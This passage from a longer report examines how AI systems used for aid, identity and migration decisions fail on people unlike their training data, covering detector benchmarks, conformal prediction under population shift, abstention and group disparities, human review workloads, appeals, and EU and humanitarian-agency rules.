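3. Divide this by the average distance between training places to get a dissimilarity index.
4. Exclude the new place if its index is above a threshold.

In one example, the nearest training place is 2.46 units away and the average distance between training places is 2.29 units, so the index is 2.46 / 2.29 = 1.07.

The threshold comes from the training places. Each one gets an index based on the nearest training place in a different test group, and the 2020 paper sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values. According to *waywiser* (2023), a description of software for assessing such models, the version published in 2021 uses the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.2 and 0.4, the threshold would be 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

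The test groups matter because survey data are often clustered. If ten training points lie in one village, each has a near-identical neighbour, and comparing them with each other would set the threshold so low that the map would exclude almost everywhere else.

Meyer and Pebesma chose their threshold using 972 simulations in which they knew the true value everywhere. In one example, with an outcome between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. Testing had given an error of 0.08, close to the error inside the area but far below the error outside it. However, the inputs in these simulations predicted the outcomes well. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between dissimilarity and error where the inputs are worse predictors, and living standards are probably such a case.

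The index can also mislead when the nearest training case is a rare exception. If only one camp was surveyed, every similar camp could still score as close to the training data. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting how many training points lie within the threshold distance.

Ndung'u and colleagues could try this method on the satellite model whose estimates bunched together before developers adapted it to displaced people. They could use their survey results to check whether the map squares least like the original training data also had the largest errors.

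### Recent tests

Most detector tests use the same people or sources in the training and test data, which makes the detectors look better than they are. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 detectors on 14 tables of data, using only test cases from new people, groups or time periods. A detector had to accept a new person if the right answer was one the model could give, and flag the case otherwise. In language identification, for example, it should accept a new Bengali speaker if Bengali is on the model's list, but flag someone who speaks an unlisted language.

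| Detector | AUROC, familiar sources in the test | AUROC, new sources only |
|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | 0.676 | 0.566 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.786 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis distance, original inputs | 0.738 | 0.712 |
| Mahalanobis distance, internal numbers | 0.856 | 0.736 |
| CCD, the researchers' own method | 0.865 | 0.818 |

With a single fixed training set, 13 of 14 detectors rated ordinary cases from new sources as further from the training data than ordinary cases from familiar sources. In a gesture dataset, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar people, 0.51 for new people, and 0.76 for gestures it had no category for. A confidence threshold between 0.51 and 0.76 would have flagged many of the new people and let most of the unknown gestures through.

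CCD reduces this problem by removing a whole group from the examples and scoring its members as if they were new. It repeats this with other groups to show what scores to expect from an ordinary newcomer. An operator can apply this idea to any detector by setting its threshold using the scores of people who are entirely absent from the training data. But if everyone in the data is a settled resident, leaving some of them out only shows how a new settled resident would score, and a refugee might score quite differently.

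A test on photographs gives a better idea of how detectors handle outsiders who look ordinary. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images that an earlier project had wrongly filed under one of a thousand known categories, such as a small aquarium fish labelled as an electric ray. When detectors accepted 95% of the images that did belong to the known categories, every combination of model and detector also accepted at least 51% of the misfiled images. The test was deliberately hard, and with leading image classifiers the error rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, another recent image set.

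Detectors that work on image categories may fail on models that estimate numbers. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 combinations of task, model and type of input outside the training data, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. Because the study tested materials, it does not show that detectors would fail on age estimates, but it gives buyers good reason to ask for results on the age model itself instead of accepting results from image classification.

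Detectors can also stop working when a supplier updates the model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 image models and found that many worked well only with models trained in the standard way. More accurate models were not always better at detecting inputs from outside the training data. The detector therefore needs to be retested after every update, even one that makes the model more accurate.

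### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that poor tuning does not fully explain these failures. An operator wants to know whether a person comes from a different population, but a distance score measures only whether the model's internal numbers are unusual, and a confidence score measures only how clearly one known answer beats the others. They found that larger models and more training data helped but did not eliminate the problem.

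Their best evidence is that a simple classifier still confused some outsiders with ordinary images after being trained on the model's internal numbers for both. In practice, a detector would not have the outsiders' numbers to train on. No detector that uses only these numbers could do better on the confused images, except by chance. In other cases the information was present but hard to find. Choosing the most useful internal numbers for one set of outsiders raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but that choice made detection worse for other sets.

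*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) shows that a detector can score badly because the test is flawed. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test counted memos as outside the training data, but the model had been trained on memos, so the test penalized the detector for correctly rating them as familiar. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

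A developer could easily make the same mistake with people. They might test a detector on refugees without noticing that the training data already include thousands of them, then discard a working detector because it didn't flag them.

Balachandran also found that a classifier trained on labelled outsiders separated them much better than ordinary detectors did, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 corrected tests. In the document tests, however, the best ordinary detector scored between 0.86 and 0.94, so "not detectable" is too strong there. The phrase fits some of the text tests better, including one in which every ordinary detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 while the classifier scored 0.88.

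Wu and colleagues' results are also more encouraging than Li and colleagues' argument suggests. Li and colleagues found that combining distance and confidence did not consistently help, but removing confidence from the combination in CCD lowered AUROC by 3.3 percentage points. The combination may help CCD because CCD first measures how far each score can be trusted for new people. Even so, an AUROC of 0.818 means that a randomly chosen outsider scores lower than a randomly chosen ordinary case 18% of the time.

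When an operator knows a group is missing, collecting examples from it is probably better than relying on a general detector, and using those examples to improve the model may be better still. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a system to handle a new hospital or an unfamiliar style of handwriting, not just flag it, and that the two aims can conflict. When they trained a model to be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

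### How many flags are right

Even a detector much better than most of those above produces many false alarms when outsiders are rare. If 2% of 100,000 users are outside the training data, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 1,600 people correctly and 4,900 wrongly.

| | Outside the training data | Inside the training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
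| Users | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags, or about 25%, are correct, and the detector misses 400 outsiders. The best result on the hard image test was catching 49% of outsiders. At that rate, the detector would raise 5,880 flags, of which 980 would be correct, and would miss 1,020 outsiders.

The share of correct flags also depends on where the operator uses the detector. With the original catch rate of 80%, it changes as follows:

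| Share of users outside the training data | Flags per 100,000 users | Share of flags that are right | Outsiders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5,150 | 3% | 40 |
| 2% | 6,500 | 25% | 400 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 80% | 4,000 |

Nearly all of a detector's flags might be false alarms at a national benefits office, while most of its flags could be correct at a refugee reception centre. But the detector would also miss far more people at the reception centre, so a high share of correct flags does not prove that it finds most people outside the training data.

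Lowering the threshold would catch more outsiders but also flag more ordinary users, so it helps only if the operator has enough staff to review everyone flagged.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of flagging people, a system can give a range of answers that is wide enough to be right a chosen share of the time. Conformal prediction does this for almost any model. For an age estimate, it works like this:

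1. Collect *n* calibration cases, people whose true age is known and whose photographs the model did not learn from.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error for each of them.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a hit rate of 1 − *α*, take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and call it *q*.
5. Give each new person the range from the estimate minus *q* to the estimate plus *q*.

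With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, *q* is the 90th smallest error. If *q* is 3.5 years and the model estimates a girl's age at 19.2, her range is 15.7 to 22.7. Because the range includes ages on both sides of 18, the system should abstain from deciding whether she is an adult.

If new people come from the same population as the calibration cases, the range contains the true age at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor model, whose errors make the range wider.

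The guarantee does not apply to each person or group separately, so a high hit rate, like high overall accuracy, can hide frequent errors in a small minority. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) found that applied studies sometimes wrongly describe these ranges as personalised. Variants of the method can give approximate guarantees for separate groups, but the operator needs to know who belongs to each group and have calibration cases from each one.

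### Why the guarantee fails when the population changes

The following table uses invented hit rates for two groups. Newcomers made up 5% of the calibration cases but are half of the people the system now serves.

| Range around the estimate | Settled residents | Newcomers | Calibration cases (5% newcomers) | Current users (50% newcomers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 years | 93% | 40% | 90% | 67% |
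| ±6 years | 99% | 81% | 98% | 90% |

The system uses a range of ±3 years because that range contained the true value for 90% of the calibration cases. It contains the true value for only 67% of current users, but the screen still labels it a 90% range.

The drop can be much larger in practice. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a target hit rate of 90%. On the first dataset, the hit rates were between 80% and 98%. On a demonstration set from another database of patient records, they were 57 to 76 percentage points lower, at about 21% to 25%. The study used the second set as a stress test, so this is probably close to a worst case.

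### Reweighting, and where it breaks down

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced a correction that gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new users:

w(x) = frequency of people like *x* among new users / their frequency among calibration cases

In the example, each newcomer gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and each settled resident gets 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53. The method then takes the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, which widens the range to ±6 years and restores the 90% hit rate. That rate is an average over both groups, and only 81% of newcomers get a range that contains their age.

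When the operator doesn't know the frequencies, a classifier that tells new cases from calibration cases can estimate the weights. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that reweighting also makes the hit rate less reliable, because a few cases now count for a lot. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

(Σw)² / Σw²

If 50 of 1,000 calibration cases are newcomers, and those 50 are weighted to provide half of the evidence about errors, the effective sample size is about 190. A few unusual photographs among the newcomers could then change everyone's range.

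If the calibration data contain no newcomers, the correction fails. The weight for a newcomer becomes 0.50 / 0, which is undefined, and giving settled residents more weight cannot show how large the errors for newcomers are. The mathematical guarantee in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) therefore requires that every kind of person among the new users could also have appeared in the calibration data.

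Used correctly, the method gives some warning of this. It includes the new person's own weight in the total, and if that weight is more than 10% of the total, the 90% range becomes unlimited. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000, the threshold is a weight of about 111. A range that covers every age is useless as an estimate, but it is appropriate for a person about whom the data contain no information, and the system should treat it as an abstention. The warning can fail because software estimates the weights from a few cases and may return an ordinary-looking number, such as 8, for someone whose true weight is infinite.

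### Unusual people and wrong answers

Detectors flag unusual people, but an operator mainly wants to find wrong answers. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge this limitation in their own method, because a model can happen to be right about a place unlike any in its training data. In the MOOD study, the models made larger errors on materials outside the training data than on ordinary ones in 153 of the 264 combinations. In the other 111, or 42%, they did at least as well on the outside materials.

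The difference matters a lot in the example with 100,000 users. Suppose the model is wrong about 30% of outsiders and 5% of everyone else, and the detector is no better at flagging the people the model is wrong about.

| | Wrong answers | Wrong answers the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the training data | 600 | 480 |
| Inside the training data | 4,900 | 245 |
| Total | 5,500 | 725 |

The detector flagged 80% of the wrong answers about outsiders but only 13% of all wrong answers. The model was right about 5,775 of the 6,500 people the detector flagged. The detector may still be worthwhile for protecting a group that has few other ways to correct a mistake, but it is a poor substitute for general quality control.

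Some methods try to predict wrong answers directly. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually test this separately from detecting outsiders, although a real system meets ordinary people and outsiders together. Yu and colleagues measured how well detectors find bad predictions, on a scale where abstaining at random scores 0 and abstaining on the worst predictions first scores 1. The detectors scored between 0.14 and 0.37 on average, so they found bad predictions better than chance, even though they hardly recognised outsiders.

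A model can also be wrong about a person whose record looks ordinary. Two refugee families might have records that show the same family size, schooling, former occupations and district, but only one has a parent who is allowed to work. That family spends $120 per person a month, and the other spends $70. A formula that predicts $95 for both would put them above an aid cutoff of $87, and the poorer family would get nothing. Because the two records are identical, no detector that uses only those records can tell the families apart.

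This can affect everyone at once after a crisis. When Lebanon's currency collapsed, a distance score based on refugees' unchanged registration details would not have shown that the spending predictions had become wrong. Reweighting cannot fix this, because it assumes that people with the same measurements still have the same range of outcomes. To notice the change, an agency would have to visit a sample of families, including families that no detector has flagged, and compare their real spending with the predictions.

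### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

Abstaining on uncertain cases usually raises a system's average accuracy on the rest, but it may help some groups much more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this in five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text by comparing models' accuracy on all cases with their accuracy on only the cases they answered with high confidence.

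The following figures are from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

| | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the model answers only the most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the lowest accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Group with the next-lowest accuracy | 77% | 95% |
| Gap | 12 points | 20 points |

Both groups benefited, but the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a set of celebrity photographs, abstaining more often lowered accuracy for the group that already had the lowest, because the model's confident predictions about that group were wrong more often than its less confident ones.

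A model can be confidently wrong about a person outside its training data when it relies on a shortcut that works for most people. In the X-ray data, many patients with fluid around the lungs already had a chest tube to drain it, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would then be confidently wrong about patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment. Similarly, an age-estimation model that had learned to treat weathered skin as a sign of adulthood might confidently classify a teenager who had spent months outdoors as an adult, and having the model abstain on low-confidence cases would not prevent that error.

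The models in these tests are old, and newer ones may rely less on such shortcuts. But if a model of any age makes many confident errors on a group, removing the uncertain cases leaves those errors in place.

Using a detector instead of confidence could cause the opposite problem. In the example with 100,000 users, the system abstains on 80% of outsiders and 5% of everyone else. If reviewing those cases takes three weeks and other decisions are immediate, outsiders wait 17 days on average and everyone else waits about one day. Outsiders may get more accurate decisions, but three weeks is a long time to wait for food or shelter.

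An operator needs to know how often the system abstains for each group and how accurate it is when it does decide. Overall accuracy on the cases it decides could improve simply because the system stopped deciding cases from a group it handled badly.

Jones and colleagues got better results when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires a group label for each training case, but not for a new person. For stateless and undocumented people, that could mean creating a list that many of them have good reason to avoid. A developer could limit the risk by using a small group of volunteers and deleting the labels after training, but with few volunteers the model might not learn enough to close the accuracy gap.

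## What to do when the system cannot handle a person

When a fingerprint does not match, or a detector flags someone as unlike the training data, the person usually still needs an answer. Staff can try again, accept other evidence, provide the service provisionally, send the case to a reviewer or refuse. The operator should decide which of these to use before launch, because a clerk with a long queue and no instructions may refuse.

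### Comparing the fallbacks

| Response | When it suits | Harm if it is the wrong choice | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | The scan, photograph or recording was poor | Lost hours and another failure | The person |
| Accept other evidence | The register is incomplete or wrong | Someone gets through with a false statement | The agency |
| Serve provisionally | Waiting would hurt, and the agency can afford some mistakes | Someone ineligible receives help | The agency, or others if money is short |
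| Send to a reviewer | The evidence conflicts | A long wait, or the same mistake again | The person |
| Refuse | There is strong evidence that the person does not qualify | Someone eligible goes without | The person and their family |

Let *q* be the chance that a person is eligible, *H* the harm of wrongly refusing them and *C* the cost of wrongly serving them. Provisional service does less harm on average than refusal when

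q × H > (1 − q) × C, or q > C / (H + C)

Suppose 100 people fail a fingerprint check at a food distribution, 95 of them are eligible, and a ration costs $30. Feeding all 100 wastes $150, while refusing them all leaves 95 eligible people without food. If refusing an eligible person is four times as bad as wasting a ration, it is better to feed everyone who fails the check provisionally whenever more than 20% of them are eligible. An agency may be stricter than that because its accounts show wasted rations but not the hunger of families it refuses.

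Provisional help, such as a temporary card, should last until the person's case is decided. If the card expires after 30 days and the review takes 60, the person loses the service even though no one has decided against them. People who answered honestly should not have to repay what they received, because repayment demands did so much harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Some decisions cannot be provisional. An agency cannot easily reverse a resettlement flight, and placing someone in a children's home affects the other children there. The UK's current rules accept the risk to those children by giving young asylum seekers the benefit of the doubt.

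For most services, a sensible order is one retry under better conditions, then other evidence, with provisional help during any review.

### How much time review takes

In the earlier example, a detector flagged 6,500 of 100,000 users. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take

6,500 × 20 / 60 ≈ 2,170 hours

or about 1.4 years of work for one full-time employee who works 1,600 hours a year. If all the cases arrived during a one-month registration drive, the operator would need 14 or 15 reviewers. Only 1,600 of the people flagged were really outside the training data, so staff would spend about 80 minutes for each of them.

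Twenty minutes may be too little time for someone without papers, whose case can require an interpreter and calls to witnesses. If one case in ten took three hours, the total would rise to 3,900 hours.

Even a small shortage of reviewers causes long waits. If about 540 cases arrive each month and staff can finish 500, the backlog after a year is about 480 cases, nearly a month's work, and after two years it is twice that. The operator can hire more reviewers or flag fewer people, but should not quietly shorten the reviews.

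UNHCR already uses AI to look for irregularities in registration data. Its staff interview and register an average of 100,000 refugees a month, according to its AI strategy (UNHCR, 2025). If the software wrongly flagged 5% of them (an illustrative figure) and each review took 20 minutes, staff would spend about 1,670 hours a month reviewing those cases, enough work for 11 people.

Other software could free some of that time. UNHCR conducts 25,000 interviews a year to decide who is a refugee, and estimates that automated transcription could save up to 25,000 hours. That would be enough for 75,000 short reviews, more than the 60,000 a year in this example. But the transcription would have to work with several languages, interpreters and poor recordings, which UNHCR calls a technical challenge.

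### Do reviewers correct the software or copy it?

Review helps only if staff correct more errors than they introduce. In the same example, the software was wrong about 725 of the 6,500 people flagged and right about the other 5,775.

| What reviewers do | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix 60% of errors and change 5% of right answers | 435 | 289 | 146 fewer |
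| Fix 60% of errors and change 8% of right answers | 435 | 462 | 27 more |
| Change 11% of all answers at random | 80 | 635 | 555 more |

Reviewers in the first and last rows both overrule the software in about 11% of cases, but with opposite results. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that human oversight works. A rate near zero is a warning sign, though it could also mean that the software is nearly always right.

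In the Swiss trial of GeoMatch, placement officers followed nearly every recommendation without knowing which were random. They had little information about where a particular refugee would find work, so this does not prove that they were careless. But a reviewer with no more information than the software can rarely correct it.

Better information is not enough if staff treat the computer's result as final, as some Kenyan registrars did when applicants showed them birth certificates or their parents' ID cards. Reviewers can also make mistakes without software, as UK officers did when they mistook children for adults.

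None of these cases directly tests whether reviewers catch software errors. An operator could run such a test before launch:

1. Collect 200 closed cases whose correct answers are known from reliable evidence.
2. Attach the software's output to each case, and replace it with a wrong answer in 50 of them.
3. Show the output to a random half of the reviewers and hide it from the others.
4. Compare how often the two groups get the 50 altered cases wrong, and then the other 150.

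If the reviewers who see the output do much worse on the altered cases, they are copying it. They may also do better on the other 150, so the operator needs both results to decide whether to show the output. As a compromise, reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing it. The test should include people without papers, because reviewers may trust the software more when they have little other evidence.

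### Why appeals ask for missing documents

People reviewing an appeal often consider the same question and accept the same kinds of evidence as in the original decision. Someone who was refused because they had no birth certificate then has to produce one to succeed, so the people with the weakest records have the least chance of correcting them. Officials have some reason to insist on documents, since a false statement is easier to make than a false certificate and they may be blamed for approving a fraud.

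Late birth registration is a common example. Officials may ask for affidavits or even a court judgment as well as the parents' ID cards, according to the World Bank. Some countries require the father to be present or ask for a marriage certificate. Families may also have to pay fees, and several trips to an office can cost them more than the fees.

Displaced people face further obstacles. Parents whose child is born abroad may be unable to reach their country's consulate, and refugees may be afraid to contact theirs. The fifteen-year-old girl with a Syrian mother could be asked for a certificate that only the government her family fled can issue.

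Even schemes designed to include stateless people can require documents. The Philippines gives stateless people access to its national ID, but one route requires a visa valid for at least six months, which someone born in the country without citizenship is unlikely to have.

People cannot prepare an appeal if they don't know why they were refused. According to the World Bank, officials often don't give reasons or tell people what remedies are available. An undocumented person without lawful residence also has a reason not to appeal, because appealing gives the authorities their name and address.

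When a person cannot get one document without another, officials can accept other evidence. The World Bank recommends accepting statements from respected community members about where a person was born and who their parents are. It also considers leaving unverified details about a parent blank better than leaving a child unregistered. Officials could look for evidence themselves, for example in school and clinic records, instead of sending the applicant to collect it.

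### The World Bank's procedure for refusals

The World Bank's ten recommendations for ID systems include enrolment without proof of nationality, help from paralegals, grievance procedures and monitoring. A country can let people enrol with proof of identity and residence, and record their nationality as "not collected" or "unknown". It then needs to give clerks written instructions, because they may otherwise keep asking for proof of nationality out of habit.

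If an official still refuses someone, the recommended procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The official records the refusal and the reason, and gives the reason to the applicant.
2. The record raises a flag in the system, and a different official reviews the case.
3. If the second official also refuses, the applicant can go to an independent grievance body.
4. The applicant can also go to court.

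The second official needs the authority to accept other evidence. Otherwise, they will search the same register, find the same gap and refuse again. Referring people to legal help at the first visit, as Manby suggests, would settle some cases before an appeal.

The World Bank also advises tracking how often people from at-risk groups enrol, use their ID and are refused. The recorded refusal rate can be too low if clerks turn people away before opening a file. Suppose 200 people from a minority visit an office, clerks send 80 away at the counter, and officials refuse 12 of the remaining 120. The recorded refusal rate would be 10%, but 92 of the 200 visitors, or 46%, would have left without an ID. Counting visitors at the door for a week, or sending in test applicants, could reveal the difference.

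### Evidence that these measures work

The best figures are for paralegals, community members with some legal training who help people apply for identity documents and challenge refusals. In Kenya, paralegals from the Nubian minority opened more than 1,200 cases in 18 months, and hundreds of people received documents. In Bangladesh, more than 1,400 Urdu speakers received documents in a year.

These numbers come from a 2014 blog post and have no comparison group. Some of the people might have obtained documents without help, and paralegals may have chosen cases they expected to win. Still, accompanying someone to an office is a plausible remedy when a clerk ignores the rules, though it would help much less when the law itself excludes the person.

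Governments have also issued documents on a large scale. Burkina Faso has given civil registration and nationality papers to more than 516,000 people since 2019, including displaced people and their host communities. Mozambique has sent mobile teams to two provinces, where some people had lost their papers while fleeing violence. This is good evidence that a state can reach people without papers, though it doesn't show how many people were missed.

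Surveys of Kenya's formerly stateless Shona community measured what happened after people gained citizenship. Following a government decision in 2021, 1,670 people became citizens and received ID documents.

| Share of the Shona community with | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank account | 9% | 35% |
| A mobile wallet | 52% | 97% |
| Health insurance | 4% | 11% |

The World Bank attributes the improvement to citizenship. That is plausible for bank accounts, which require an ID card in Kenya, but other Kenyans may also have gained accounts and mobile wallets over those five years. A comparison with neighbours who had always been citizens would give a better estimate of citizenship's effect. Because the people surveyed became citizens, the surveys are also weak evidence that an ID card alone would help someone who remains stateless.

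The World Bank gives sound reasons for grievance procedures and monitoring, but no comparable results. A government that cannot afford paralegals and independent reviewers everywhere at once could introduce them in a random order, as Jharkhand did with its scanners, and compare the offices that have them with those still waiting. The comparison should measure how many eligible people receive a document or service, because a rise in complaints could mean either worse decisions or an easier complaints procedure.

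### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems that public authorities use to:

- decide eligibility for essential benefits and services
- assess the security, health or irregular migration risk that a person poses
- help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
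- detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum or border control, except by verifying travel documents

According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of these duties, which had been due to apply from 2 August.

| System | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| New high-risk systems of the kinds listed above | 2 December 2027 |
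| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly after 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of the EU's large shared databases placed on the market before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Germany's dialect software would probably count as high-risk because it helps officials examine asylum claims. But BAMF has used the software since 2017, so the agency may have until August 2030 to comply.

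Once the duties apply, a public authority must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover which groups the system may harm and how people can complain. The authority must assign trained staff who have the power to overrule the system and can recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it. The authority must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

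Migration and asylum systems have two exemptions. When software identifies someone remotely by biometrics, two people must normally confirm the result before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check in migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Authorities also register their migration, asylum and border systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. A lawyer therefore cannot look up whether an office uses such a system, which makes the duty to tell the applicant more important.

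Any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, so an aid group could complain without naming an undocumented client. The authority can order a system to be changed or withdrawn, but this does not itself reverse a decision about one applicant, who may still need an ordinary appeal. Complaints about the duties for high-risk systems will achieve little until those duties apply.

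Amendments to the EU AI Act now let organisations that use AI, not only providers of high-risk systems, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. They must first consider less sensitive data, may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and must delete it afterwards. The change does not oblige anyone to look for bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### Rules at UNHCR and the Red Cross

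UNHCR's AI strategy commits the agency to assess risks at the planning stage, test for bias, keep people in charge and involve displaced and stateless people in design. The agency is developing a tool to speed up refugee status decisions, which will look for delays and will not decide who is a refugee. In July 2026, UNHCR (2026) again described strict internal standards and sustained human oversight as essential. These commitments are useful, but they set no maximum error rate or deadline for reviewing a case.

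The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted an AI policy in 2024 and says people must always control decisions that affect someone's life, rights or dignity. According to a third-party summary of its separate biometrics policy, the ICRC's leadership reviews that policy at least every three years, and the data protection officer reports each year on whether the biometric work is still necessary and proportionate. That yearly check is a good model because an agency may keep collecting fingerprints long after the original reason has gone.

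Many smaller organisations have no such rules. In 2026, 75% of humanitarian practitioners regularly used AI tools for work, but fewer than a quarter of organisations had a formal AI policy, according to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Ethical AI use and decision making in humanitarian work* (2026). These figures can't be combined to estimate how many staff work without a policy, because the first is a share of practitioners and the second is a share of organisations. Having a policy also doesn't guarantee effective safeguards. *Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024), an essay on drafting the ICRC's policy, describes aid organisations as struggling to find them.

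### Redress against agencies with immunity

UN agencies have immunity from national courts, so a person they wrongly refuse usually cannot sue them. The person can complain to the agency or ask it to correct or delete their data, which UNHCR's policy allows. The 1946 convention that gives the UN its immunity also requires it to provide a way to settle private-law disputes, but it is doubtful whether a dispute over a wrong entry in an aid database would count as one.

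A person can sometimes take the government to court, as Kenyan citizens listed in refugee records did. A lawsuit is of little use when a single agency runs the system and makes the decision.

Agencies could voluntarily accept outside review, for example by an ombudsperson who can order them to correct a record or restore aid. Donors and host governments could require such review, with a deadline for answering each request, as a condition of funding or data sharing.

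### When to collect less data

Holding the data needed to prevent an error can be more dangerous than the error itself. UNHCR warns that a leak revealing people's ethnicity, religion, legal status or reasons for seeking asylum could threaten their lives. A later government could also use a register to find people whom an earlier government had promised to protect.

The World Bank recommends deciding country by country whether an ID system should record that a person is stateless. The system can record this in a protected part of the database if doing so clearly benefits the person, for example by giving them access to services. If the record could lead to discrimination or other harm, the system should not collect the information.

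Collecting no personal data also has drawbacks. Suppose an agency feeds 10,000 people without registering them, and 3% take a second ration, using 300 extra rations. A biometric register might prevent that, but if 200 people stayed away because they feared deportation, the agency would save 300 rations and leave 200 people without food. If only five stayed away, and food was so short that other families needed the 300 rations, registration could be the better choice.

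Agencies have intermediate options, such as marking fingers with ink to prevent people from collecting twice on the same day. They can also store a fingerprint template only on a card that the person keeps. Staff can then verify the cardholder without a central database, but they cannot search for duplicates, and someone who loses the card has to enrol again.

Less data also makes unequal errors harder to find. An agency that does not record ethnicity cannot calculate a minority's refusal rate from its own files. A small study of volunteers can provide an estimate without a permanent list of people's ethnicity, if people trust the agency enough to take part.

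### When not to deploy

The case for not using an AI system is strongest when a mistake is irreversible, nobody can check the answers and there is no working fallback. Facial age estimation for people without identity documents comes close to meeting all three conditions. But UK officers also make mistakes when they judge age, so a government that rejects the software still needs to improve its existing procedure.

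For other tasks, a simpler service may already be good enough. Until speech recognition can handle Rohingya, an aid agency could record complaints and have a Rohingya speaker listen to them. At five minutes a message, one person could handle about 80 in a seven-hour day.
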